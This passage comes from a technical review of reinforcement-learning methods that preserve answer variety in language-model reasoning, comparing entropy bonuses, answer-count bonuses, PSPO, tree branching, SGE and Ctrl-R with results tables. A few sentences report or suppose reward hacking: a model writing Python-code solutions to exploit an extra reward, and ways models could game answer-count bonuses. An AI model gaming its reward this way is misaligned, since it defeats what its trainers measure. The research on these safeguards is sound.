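The ordinary entropy bonus raised accuracy on two tests and lowered it on the other two. The entropy-based advantage raised accuracy on all four and recovered some of the pass@k that GRPO had lost, but with 16 attempts on MATH-500 it still scored 15 points below the base model. An AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

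The accuracy gains were larger when PPO replaced GRPO, ranging from 2.6 to 4.3 points. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, accuracy changed by at most half a point, and pass@128 on AMC fell from 69.9% to 65.1%.

### Exploring only on hard problems

Variety should matter most on problems the model can't yet solve. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Know When to Explore* with a toy task in which a policy has to find a peak in reward. A policy trained to stay uncertain did best when the peak was narrow, but one trained to become more certain did better when the peak was wide.

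Their method for language models, DACE, uses the failure rate among 16 rollouts to measure difficulty. It gives a small extra reward to uncertain solutions if more than 40% of the rollouts fail, and to confident solutions if not. On the same four tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.9% accuracy with DACE, compared with 45.9% with GRPO. DACE's lead on AIME 2025 grew from 1.2 points at 16 attempts to 3.3 at 128.

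Li and colleagues then varied the 40% threshold:

| Failure rate above which training favours uncertainty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% (always favour confidence) | 45.4% |
| 20% | 45.3% |
| 40% | 46.9% |
| 60% | 46.3% |
| 80% | 47.6% |
| 100% (always favour uncertainty) | 46.7% |

Always favouring uncertainty tripled the length of the solutions and scored less than a point higher than GRPO. The best threshold is hard to identify from these runs. As the threshold rose from 40% to 100%, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 17.5%, 15.4%, 20.7% and then 15.6%, which looks more like variation between runs than a real pattern.

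In early runs, the model learned to exploit the extra reward by writing solutions containing Python code, so Li and colleagues gave such solutions a reward of zero and limited the certainty score.

### Lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Entropy measures variety token by token, so it can be high even when a model is only rewording the same method. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) instead counted different final answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They first used these counts to find when variety disappears.

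The researchers treated a training run as one long series of samples. A run that draws 16 solutions to each question in every pass through the data has drawn 160 per question after ten passes, so they compared it with 160 solutions per question from the untrained base model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on an easy set of 7,500 mathematics questions and a harder set of 3,840. At first the training run solved new questions faster than the base model, but it then slowed down and eventually had solved fewer questions than the base model had with the same number of samples.

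GRPO gets no signal from a question on which every rollout fails. If each question had its own parameters, the model would keep answering its unsolved questions exactly as the base model does, and the training run could never fall behind the base model. But the questions share parameters, and as the model settled on one answer to the questions it had solved, its answers to the unsolved ones also became less varied. It gave fewer different answers to them than the base model gave to its own unsolved questions.

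The model's chance of solving an unsolved problem can therefore fall during training, even though no rollout on that problem has changed the model.

### A bonus for rare answers

A solution can take an enormous number of forms, but the base model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so a program can easily keep count. Song and colleagues give each rollout a bonus of

min(1, 1/√N)

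where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question so far in training. The first appearance earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. They multiply the bonus by 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and add it to the advantage. The model could cheat by writing its usual reasoning and putting a different number at the end. To prevent this, the update skips the tokens of the final answer and changes only the reasoning.

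The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. It comes from a method for gambling-type problems, where payouts are noisy and it takes many trials to estimate a choice's average payout. A checker always grades the same mathematical answer the same way, so one trial is enough. Yet a wrong answer that has come up nine times still earns a bonus of 0.33, and Song and colleagues suspect that continuing to encourage known mistakes hurts performance on new problems.

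They therefore subtracted a baseline so that the bonus could be negative. With a baseline of 0.5, answers seen 1, 4 and 100 times receive bonuses of +0.5, 0 and −0.4. They used 0.5 on the harder questions and 1 on the easy ones, where the bonus can't rise above 0 and so only penalizes repetition. They switched the bonus off when every rollout in a group was correct, since it would otherwise penalize correct answers.

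It isn't obvious why this works better. Song and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change a policy-gradient update on average. The benefit presumably comes from the subtraction's effect on small groups of rollouts, or from the rule for all-correct groups.

A second version subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group. An answer that the model has given hundreds of times can still get a positive score if the other answers in the group are even more familiar.

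The third version penalises repetition within the group, without using history. If five of eight rollouts give the same answer, each matches four others and scores −4/8, or −0.5, while an answer that appears once scores 0. The model could exploit the historical count by writing the same rarely seen answer eight times, and the within-group penalty by returning to the same eight different wrong answers on every pass.

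The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over three runs, on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and two AIME tests. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32, in percent.

| Training | Llama, easy questions | Llama, harder questions | Qwen, easy questions | Qwen, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
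| Group-average baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| Constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Within-group penalty | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The within-group penalty raised pass@32 in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points, but much of this gain comes from avoiding a late decline. Llama's pass@32 with ordinary GRPO on the easy questions peaked at 46.5%, higher than the final score of any of the bonus methods, so stopping early would have preserved more variety than any bonus did.

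When best checkpoints are compared, which is fairer to GRPO, the constant baseline still improved pass@1 in every setting, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, but its effect on pass@32 ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.5. So the method that explores most widely over a whole training run mainly improved single-attempt accuracy and did little to increase variety at test time.

Extra variety sometimes brought no benefit. Song and colleagues trained Llama only on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts. Llama solved more of them with the bonus methods than with GRPO, but no method meaningfully improved the test results. In a separate check on Qwen, the within-group penalty increased the number of different answers per eight rollouts from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and left it at 2.3 on solved ones.

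Counting answers has a theoretical limit as well. Song and colleagues prove that having few possible answers doesn't by itself make the search easier, because in the worst case the learner still has to try a large share of all possible solutions. The search becomes easier only if learning about one solution also teaches the model about others with the same answer. That is plausible for language models, but counting answers ignores how each answer was reached, so invalidly crossing out the sixes in 16/64 adds one to the count for 1/4, just as dividing properly does.

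### The part of accuracy that rewards agreement

The penalty for repeated answers may work because it cancels something in the usual objective. Fan (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond Sharpening*, which first divides a model's errors into four layers. A lower temperature removes the first layer. A majority vote over 16 attempts removes the second, because the right answer is already the most common one. In the third, the right answer appears but a wrong one is more common, and in the fourth, the right answer never appears in 16 attempts.

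The sizes of the layers are simple differences between scores. The third, for example, is pass@16 minus the accuracy of the majority vote. Fan measured them on MATH-500 before and after 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Layer of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature removes it | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote removes it | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer present but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
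| Right answer never appears | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement came from removing errors that better sampling or voting could have removed without training. The third layer grew by the equivalent of only six problems out of 500, in one small model, so this is weak evidence that GRPO suppresses outvoted answers. It is clearer that the last two layers did not improve.

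Fan explains the pattern with an identity. Let q* be the probability of the right answer and Σq² the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. Then

pass@1 = ½ (2q* − Σq²) + ½ Σq²

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42. The first part is ½ × (0.8 − 0.42) = 0.19 and the second is ½ × 0.42 = 0.21. Together they make 0.40, the probability of the right answer.

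The algebra is trivial, because the same term is subtracted and added back, but the two parts measure different things. Σq² is the chance that two attempts agree, whether or not they are right, so the second part grows whenever the model concentrates on any answer. The first part is half the Brier score, which forecasters use because it is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Fan proves that no other split of pass@1 combines a score with this property and a term that does not depend on the right answer.

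The difference matters for problems the model can't tell apart. Suppose 70% of them have the answer A, and the other 30% contain a subtle extra condition that makes the answer B. Always answering A gives an accuracy of 70%, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives only 58%, so training on pass@1 favours always answering A. The Brier score favours the mixture, which scores 0.58 against 0.40 for always answering A. With the mixture, 16 attempts at a B problem will almost certainly include a right answer, so the model can still learn the subtle condition later, which it can't do if it always answers A.

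Fan's method, PSPO, removes the agreement term by subtracting from each rollout's reward the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages would be:

| Answer | Ordinary advantage | PSPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right (0.4) | +0.60 | +0.62 |
| Common wrong answer (0.5) | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| Rare wrong answer (0.1) | −0.40 | −0.08 |

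(The ordinary column leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) PSPO also learns from groups in which every rollout fails, because it discourages the most common wrong answer. But it encourages all the rare answers equally and has no information about which might be right.

PSPO's penalty is close to Song and colleagues' within-group penalty, with two main differences. PSPO gives the penalty exactly the same weight as the reward, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would change the balance between penalty and reward from problem to problem. PSPO also corrects a bias from subtracting the group mean, which would leave about 14% of the agreement term in place in a group of eight. In the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the agreement term to improve single-attempt accuracy.

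### Training on pass@k directly

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed maximising pass@k itself instead. The program can treat k rollouts as one attempt that succeeds if any of them is right. If each rollout has probability p of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), compared with 1 for ordinary accuracy. For k = 8, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets about 7.5 times its usual weight, and one that it solves half the time gets one-sixteenth. This shifts training from problems the model often solves to those it rarely solves, but a problem with p = 0 still gives no signal.

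In pass@k training, only the probability of the right answer matters, so variety isn't rewarded directly. The training still favours a mixture of answers because a second guess helps when the first may be wrong. Fan calculates the best policy for a set of indistinguishable problems on which three answers are right 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time. The best policy under pass@1 always gives the first answer, while under pass@4 it divides the attempts 51%, 33% and 16%, somewhat more evenly than the true frequencies.

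MaxRL, a 2026 method, sums pass@k over many values of k, giving less weight to larger values. Fan compared it with PSPO in simulations where each problem has five possible answers and the problems share parameters. In the simulation shown in the table, the model learns to distinguish problems only a tenth as fast as it learns general preferences between answers.

| Training | Pass@1, temperature 1 | Pass@1, temperature 0.6 | Pass@16 |
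|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| GRPO + entropy bonus | 77.6% | 79.3% | 90.8% |
| MaxRL | 75.9% | 79.4% | 96.1% |
| PSPO, first stage only | 72.3% | 77.9% | 97.8% |
| PSPO, both stages | 75.4% | 78.8% | 95.8% |

PSPO kept far more variety than GRPO, with little or no gain in accuracy. MaxRL did slightly better than the full PSPO method on all three measures in this simulation, though Fan emphasises PSPO's advantage over GRPO. In another simulation, where the model couldn't distinguish the problems, the first stage of PSPO raised pass@16 from 64.5% to 90.3% but lowered pass@1 from 64.4% to 46.6%. Fan hasn't yet published results from training a language model with PSPO, so it is unclear which simulation real training resembles.

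### Novelty in the model's representations

Answer counts can't distinguish two methods that reach the same answer, and they don't work for essays or proofs. A bonus could instead depend on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. In random network distillation, a standard technique, a small network learns to predict the output of another network whose parameters are random and fixed. Its error is small for inputs like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as a novelty bonus. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues that uses this technique to make a language model try different reasoning.

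This kind of novelty doesn't require a new method, because a new layout or phrasing also changes the representation. Different measures of variety can also disagree about the same model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scored the correct solutions of Qwen2.5 models on the variety of their equations, their wording and their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). On MATH-500, a diversity method called R1-Zero-Div scored 0.99 for equations, compared with 0.32 under GRPO, but its wording score was 0.33, compared with 0.36. Another method tripled the embedding score but reduced the variety of wording. A trial that reports only the measure its method rewards can therefore be misleading.

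### When punishing mistakes narrows the policy

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute the loss of variety to how models learn from wrong answers. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training discourages the third. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so the lost probability has to go elsewhere, and the gradient favours the token that is already most likely. After one step of size 1 on the tokens' scores, the probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability even though training did not discourage it. Huo and colleagues call this probability squeezing.

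A method called steering probability squeezing alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates a sample of its own rollouts. To move probability away from the dominant solution, the sample favors rollouts to which the model assigned low probability and consists mostly of wrong ones. The learning rate in these phases is a thousandth of GRPO's.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and tested them on five competitions of 30 problems each:

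| Compared with GRPO | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@128, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass@128, 7-billion-parameter model | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average accuracy, both models | 9 | 0 | 21 |

The smaller model clearly kept more variety than it did under GRPO, though partly because GRPO had often lowered its pass@128 below the base model's. The larger model's pass@128 rose as often as it fell. Average accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, although Huo and colleagues describe it as comparable. In the worst case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 problems, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 17.4% to 8.9% and pass@128 from 73.3% to 63.3%.

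### Gains at equal sampling cost

All these methods can use the same number of rollouts per problem as GRPO, so the comparisons are fair in that sense. Answer counts and PSPO's shares take almost no compute. The imitation phases in SPS add training but no new sampling.

However, comparing methods by number of rollouts can hide differences in rollout length. The entropy-based advantage led to much longer solutions. In one printed example, GRPO's model used 725 tokens to reach a wrong answer, while the new method used 3,023 to reach the right one. A comparison at equal numbers of tokens would allow GRPO more rollouts in training and more attempts at test time, which could close part of the gap, particularly for pass@k. The evidence for the answer-count bonuses is stronger in this respect, since they improved accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points without rewarding length or uncertainty.

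Gains of this size are also smaller than the differences between laboratories' GRPO results. Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both started from Qwen2.5-7B and report the same scores before training. After GRPO training, Cheng and colleagues' model scored 55.3% on MATH-500 and Li and colleagues' scored 82.1%. Li and colleagues' ordinary GRPO also scored higher on all four tests than Cheng and colleagues' improved method. The two groups used different training data and settings, so this doesn't show that the entropy-based advantage is useless, but it might improve a well-tuned baseline less.

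The trials on language models also scored only final answers, so some of the added variety could be the kind Rahman and colleagues saw in Llama, where many different solutions reached the right answer by reasoning that didn't support it.

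## Training trials that direct where the model branches and which strategy it tries

Diversity bonuses reward varied attempts after the model has written them. Other methods control sampling by restarting the model from chosen points in a partial solution, making it state a strategy before it acts, or pushing it towards particular kinds of reasoning.

These methods can help by finding correct solutions that ordinary sampling would miss and by showing more precisely which steps led to success. Many trials change both at once, so it is hard to tell whether the gain came from wider search or better credit assignment.

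### FR3E: restarting from uncertain points

*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method FR3E. The policy first writes a complete solution. FR3E measures the entropy at every token and marks the few tokens where it is highest. It then restarts the policy several times from just before each marked token and checks the answers. The share of correct continuations from each point estimates V, the chance of success from that partial solution.

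The advantage of a continuation from point j is

e^−(V_j − V_(j−1)) × (reward − V_j)

The first factor makes the update larger if the success rate has fallen since the previous point and smaller if it has risen. The second factor compares the continuation with others from the same point.

For example, take three branching points with four continuations each, and assume that half of all attempts from the start of the problem succeed.

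| Starting point | Correct continuations | V | First factor | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Point 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| Point 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.65 | +1.24 | −0.41 |

The success rate drops from 75% to 25% between points 2 and 3, so the first solution probably went wrong there. The one continuation that recovers from point 3 gets the largest advantage. However, the four advantages at each point add up to zero, so their effects on the text before that point cancel out. FR3E therefore teaches the policy to recover from the probable mistake but doesn't directly discourage making it.

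Four continuations are also a small sample. If the true success rate were 50% at both points, their success counts would still differ by two or more 29% of the time.

Like DAPO, FR3E discards a problem if the initial attempts all succeed or all fail, so it can't help with problems the policy never solves.

Zheng and colleagues compared FR3E with a version of GRPO that also discards such problems and uses looser clipping. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and the average over eight mathematics benchmarks.

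| Model | AIME, GRPO | AIME, FR3E | Average, GRPO | Average, FR3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 25.2% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 40.2% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.1% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

The mathematics-trained model did not improve on AIME, and none of the three models improved by more than 1.3 points on a benchmark of college mathematics. The largest gain was 7.5 points, or three more problems out of 40, by Qwen2.5-7B on the 2023 AMC.

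The comparison matched the number of training steps but not the amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues argue that matching the number of rollouts is infeasible because FR3E generates partial solutions, but they could have matched the number of generated tokens. They report no repeated training runs and no ablations (tests with one component removed). The results therefore can't show whether the branching points, the advantage formula or extra computation produced the gains.

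### What a tree of solutions adds

Restarting from partial solutions turns a group of separate rollouts into a tree. This saves tokens because several solutions share the same beginning. If every solution has 1,000 tokens, eight separate solutions use 8,000. The same number of tokens is enough for four full solutions and two new continuations from the middle of each, which makes 12 solutions. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same ratio for agents, about 1.5 times as many samples for a given budget.

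The 12 solutions aren't independent, though, because a bad opening affects every continuation. Suppose a problem has one easy choice that the model gets right 80% of the time and one hard choice that it gets right 10% of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one correct solution.

| Position of the hard choice | Eight separate solutions | Tree of 12 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 49% | 34% |
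| Second half | 49% | 62% |

Sampling solutions as a tree helps if the tree branches before the hard choice, but if it branches afterwards, sampling separate solutions is better. Zhou and Li found that models solving Countdown problems lost most of their variety at the start of the solution, so branching halfway through would be too late.

The tokens saved by sharing the start of a solution often seem to matter more than the choice of where to branch. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) compared trees with separate samples at equal numbers of generated tokens. The trees were more likely to contain a correct solution, even when they branched at random or evenly spaced points.

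The training method DATPO also uses the tree to assign credit. The basic advantage of a stretch of text is the success rate at its end minus the success rate at its start. In the FR3E example, the text between points 2 and 3 would receive an advantage of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, so training would directly discourage the probable mistake.

Finer credit assignment and wider search can be used separately. *LEAF* (2026), a method for models that process speech, assigns finer credit without generating extra rollouts. It takes ordinary separate rollouts, finds those that happen to begin with the same tokens, and assigns different advantages to the text before and after they diverge. In *TreeFlex* (2026), an agent searches more widely by moving around its own search tree, but every token in a search receives the same advantage, apart from penalties for particular turns.

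An ablation in *TreeRL* (2025) suggests that both effects contribute. TreeRL computes each step's advantage by comparing the step with the whole tree and with its alternatives at the same point, and removing either comparison reduced performance. Training on only some of the tree's solutions also reduced the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from having more solutions to train on from the same amount of generation.

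How a program combines results from later branches also affects training. *TreeAdv* (2026) compared crediting a step with the average result of its continuations and crediting it with the best one. Using the best result sped up early progress, but training then levelled off.

### Trees don't always preserve variety

DATPO gives harder problems larger trees and branches at the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy. It also adds a bonus for continuations that differ in meaning from others at the same fork, but only if their basic advantage is positive. The bonus shrinks to zero over training.

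Yu, Jang and Yu trained two small Qwen models and matched the number of generated tokens per problem across methods. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks, with k = 8 for MATH-500 and 64 for the others.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.7% / 48.2% | 30.1% / 58.3% |
| TreeRL | 21.7% / 46.1% | 30.3% / 56.7% |
| AttnRL | 21.3% / 53.0% | 30.7% / 57.4% |
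| DATPO | 22.4% / 54.9% | 31.3% / 60.4% |

AttnRL, another tree method, branches at the steps that receive the most attention inside the network. TreeRL's pass@k was lower than GRPO's for both models, so a tree method with detailed credit assignment can still leave a model with less variety. DATPO had the highest averages, but its accuracy was less than a point above the next-best method's. The pass@k scores are averages over three evaluations, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't account for differences between training runs.

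Removing the diversity bonus reduced DATPO's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.5% to 62.1% and its pass@8 from 81.7% to 81.4%. Branching at random points instead of high-entropy sentences gave 61.5% accuracy and 81.6% pass@8. Neither change made a meaningful difference to pass@8 on this benchmark.

### Is uncertainty a good guide to where to branch?

High entropy at a token may reflect only a choice of wording, and highly uncertain tokens tend to cluster. In Yu, Jang and Yu's tests before training, branching at the most uncertain tokens found a correct solution for 12.0% of problems, compared with 13.3% for branching at evenly spaced points and 17.3% for branching at uncertain sentences.

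*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes branching where the model's expected answer changes. After the model finishes a solution, the program goes back to up to 16 line breaks in it, adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at each one, and records the model's probabilities for the next token. It branches just before the step that changes these probabilities most. On mathematics, this probe adds at most 1.3% to the computation of a training step.

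The researchers first tested such rules without training. They estimated the success rate at many points in a solution by generating 16 continuations from each. Each rule then chose ten points, and the researchers measured the error in reconstructing the success-rate curve from those points. On AIME problems, the average error was 4.07 for the answer probe, 4.10 for entropy and 4.17 for random points. The best possible choice of points had an error of 2.87, so even the answer probe missed most of the changes.

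They then trained three models with different branching rules. All three used 12 rollouts per problem and the same method for assigning credit. The uncertainty rule chose the step whose tokens were least likely on average.

| Model and subject | Midpoint | Uncertainty | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 19.5% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0% | 29.0% | 34.9% |
| Nemotron-9B, mathematics | 40.9% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
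| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5% | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 28.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

Branching based on uncertainty did worse than branching at the midpoint in four of the six comparisons. This weakens the case for FR3E's branching rule, though FR3E uses single tokens instead of whole steps. The answer probe was clearly better in three comparisons and made little difference in the others.

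One reason to direct branching is that trained models often return to the same answer, and a fork provides no information about which step is better if both branches reach the same answer. In a small diagnostic test, continuations from a trained Qwen model gave the original solution's answer 63% of the time, compared with about 5% for its base model. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and also found that those from models trained with reinforcement learning differed less in meaning.

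The trees and credit formula were the same, so these results isolate the effect of the branching point. They don't show whether any gain comes from wider search or from better credit assignment, because a fork where the outcome changes also gives a more informative comparison between steps. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. Changing the probe to read four tokens instead of one raised the OLMo mathematics score from 23.3% to 26.8%, while switching to a plain GRPO update lowered it to 15.2%. Because the score is this sensitive to other settings, gains of a point or less can't establish which branching rule is best.

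Where the model branches may matter more when the feedback is richer. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), in which a model learns from a teacher instead of an outcome reward, compared branching at random points with branching at high-entropy points under equal budgets. The average mathematics score was 40.1% with random points and 43.2% with high-entropy points.

### Strategy-Guided Exploration

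Even when a model branches at a well-chosen step, the branches may be only small variations on one approach. In a phone task, for example, a model has to save a note as a .txt file by opening a menu of file types. With ordinary sampling, it instead taps slightly different places on the file name and keeps trying to type the extension there.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, vary the plan instead. The model writes out a short strategy before each action and then acts on it. In the phone example, different strategies led to taps on different parts of the screen, including the menu.

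The SGE method produces different strategies in two ways. It samples the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and the rest of the output at about 0.7, which varies the plan without adding as many errors to the action. It also stores recent strategies from earlier attempts at the same task. In a quarter of cases, it gives the model a failed strategy to criticise and asks for a better one. In other cases, less often in most settings, it gives the model a successful strategy as inspiration.

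Szot and colleagues trained separate models on four kinds of agent task. In AndroidWorld, the model operates phone apps, and in Language Rearrangement, it moves objects around a simulated house. In the coding task, it can revise a program after seeing the test results. In AppWorld, it makes calls to simulated apps. The table gives success rates on new tasks, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

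| Tasks | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% ± 0.3 | 29.2% ± 0.7 |
| AndroidWorld | 16.7% | 21.9% ± 0.3 | 36.7% ± 1.3 |
| Language Rearrangement | 42.6% | 46.0% ± 0.4 | 60.8% ± 0.6 |
| AppWorld | 47.8% | 49.3% ± 5.0 | 66.6% ± 2.9 |

These gains are much larger than those from most branching rules, and the repeated runs make them more convincing. The GRPO models also stated a strategy before acting, so the difference comes from the varied temperatures and the use of earlier strategies. In a separate check, asking for a strategy made little difference to ordinary GRPO's results.

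SGE still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so finer credit assignment can't explain its results. Those results are the clearest evidence among these trials that changing the search itself can help. Both methods used the same number of rollouts per task and the same limit on output per action, although SGE sometimes processed longer prompts because they contained old strategies.

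SGE also appears to have solved tasks that the base model could not. On the coding problems used in training, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing method reached a single-attempt success rate of 64%, while SGE reached 73%. SGE must therefore have solved some problems that the base model never did, amounting to at least 4% of the total, or about 24 of 606. SGE's single-attempt success rate also exceeded the base model's apparent ceiling in Language Rearrangement, but stayed below it in the other two settings.

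Even so, 2,048 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about one in 680. SGE also had more information than the base model, in addition to sampling differently, because it could learn from earlier failures and, in the coding task, from error messages, while the base model's attempts were independent.

Ablations with three runs each suggest that both parts of SGE matter. Using one temperature throughout, whether low or high, reduced performance. Removing failed strategies from the prompts did more harm than removing successful ones. These tests trained Qwen3-8B but used 144 coding problems that the smaller Qwen3-4B had failed in 256 attempts, so they don't show that SGE exceeded Qwen3-8B's own limits. The smallest model tested, with 600 million parameters, barely improved, probably because it couldn't produce useful strategies.

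Two strategies can be described differently and still use the same method. Szot and colleagues show two strategies for one coding problem and describe the first as direct enumeration, but as printed, both use binary search with a sliding window. Their count of distinct outcomes is better evidence of variety. They counted two programs as different if the programs failed different sets of tests, and SGE produced more distinct outcomes than GRPO.

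A successful strategy can also come with faulty reasoning. In one example, which the paper presents as a successful correction, two people in a row of buildings can move only to taller buildings further to the right. In the failed strategy, the model looked for a meeting place to the right of both people and taller than both their buildings. Any such place would work, but one person's own building might work too, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The model's critique called it necessary but not sufficient.

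### Learning to propose plans and abstractions

RLAD, which Qu, Singh and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to write an abstraction, such as a useful general idea about a problem, before solving it. It differs from SGE mainly in that it trains this ability directly but has no special mechanism for making the abstractions differ.

In Szot and colleagues' coding trial, RLAD did worse than ordinary GRPO. The trial isn't a decisive test of abstraction-first training, because they adapted RLAD to an unfamiliar type of task and used the same model to write both the abstractions and the solutions. RLAD also had a KL penalty that the other methods lacked, which they suggest may have slowed learning, so the comparison can't separate the value of abstractions from the effects of the penalty.

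Another approach selects plans by trying them. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model turns an instruction into a goal, predicts which subtasks must come first, and writes several detailed plans. An agent tries the plans, and the method repeatedly narrows the set based on the agent's success and the probability the language model assigns to each plan. Using that probability could discourage exploration, since an unusual plan starts with a low score. The method trains an agent to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about written reasoning in mathematics or code.

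### Ctrl-R: steering towards chosen reasoning patterns

In *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), researchers at UCLA and Apple specify the type of reasoning in advance. Their method, Ctrl-R, associates reasoning patterns with key phrases. For example, "working backwards" represents reasoning from the goal, and "try a small example" represents looking for a pattern.

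For each rollout, the program chooses a pattern and makes its phrases more likely to appear. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the estimated chance that the text will eventually contain one of the phrases if the model writes that token. The estimate comes from a simpler statistical model trained once to imitate the language model. After a phrase appears, the program stops adjusting the probabilities.

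Suppose the model gives the token "First" a probability of 90% and "Working" 10%. If the chance of a key phrase is 10% after "First" and 90% after "Working", multiplying each token's probability by the chance of a key phrase after it gives 0.09 for both. The steered policy therefore chooses each token half the time.

The program now samples "Working" five times as often as the model would, so an update that treated the rollouts as ordinary samples would give that choice five times its proper influence. *Importance weights* correct for this. Each token's weight is the model's own probability divided by the steered one, so "Working" gets 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and "First" gets 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. The weight of the whole rollout is the product of its token weights.

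With a full correction, steering changes which rollouts the program samples but not the average update. However, weights can become tiny over a long solution. Many were below one in 10 million, so those rollouts contribute almost nothing. Ctrl-R therefore raises each weight to the power β. With β = 0.2, a weight of 0.001 becomes 0.25, so a rare solution has much more influence.

The researchers tested three values of β on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They first trained the model for 960 steps with DAPO, then continued to step 1,600 with either DAPO or Ctrl-R.

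| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DAPO, no steering | 32.6% |
| Ctrl-R, no correction (β = 0) | 31.8% |
| Ctrl-R, partial correction (β = 0.2) | 33.9% |
| Ctrl-R, full correction (β = 1) | 32.5% |

Steering the search brought no gain when the update fully corrected for it. Results improved only when the update gave steered rollouts more influence than an unbiased correction would. The improvement has little to do with identifying good steps, because the importance weight applies to the whole rollout. However, full correction also discarded most of the signal from heavily steered rollouts, so it didn't fairly test what wider search could achieve with less extreme weights.

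With β = 0.2, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 54.9% to 56.3%. Almost half of this gain came from the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model that also processes images improved from 44.6% to 47.2% on its own six benchmarks. Putting hints about reasoning patterns in the prompt or rewarding correct solutions that contained the phrases raised the two text models' averages by less than half a point.

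The language-model scores are the best from any checkpoint, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The researchers also compared values of β on the same benchmarks used for the reported results, which could favour the chosen value. Gains of just over a point are too small to show whether Ctrl-R is better than the other forms of guidance.

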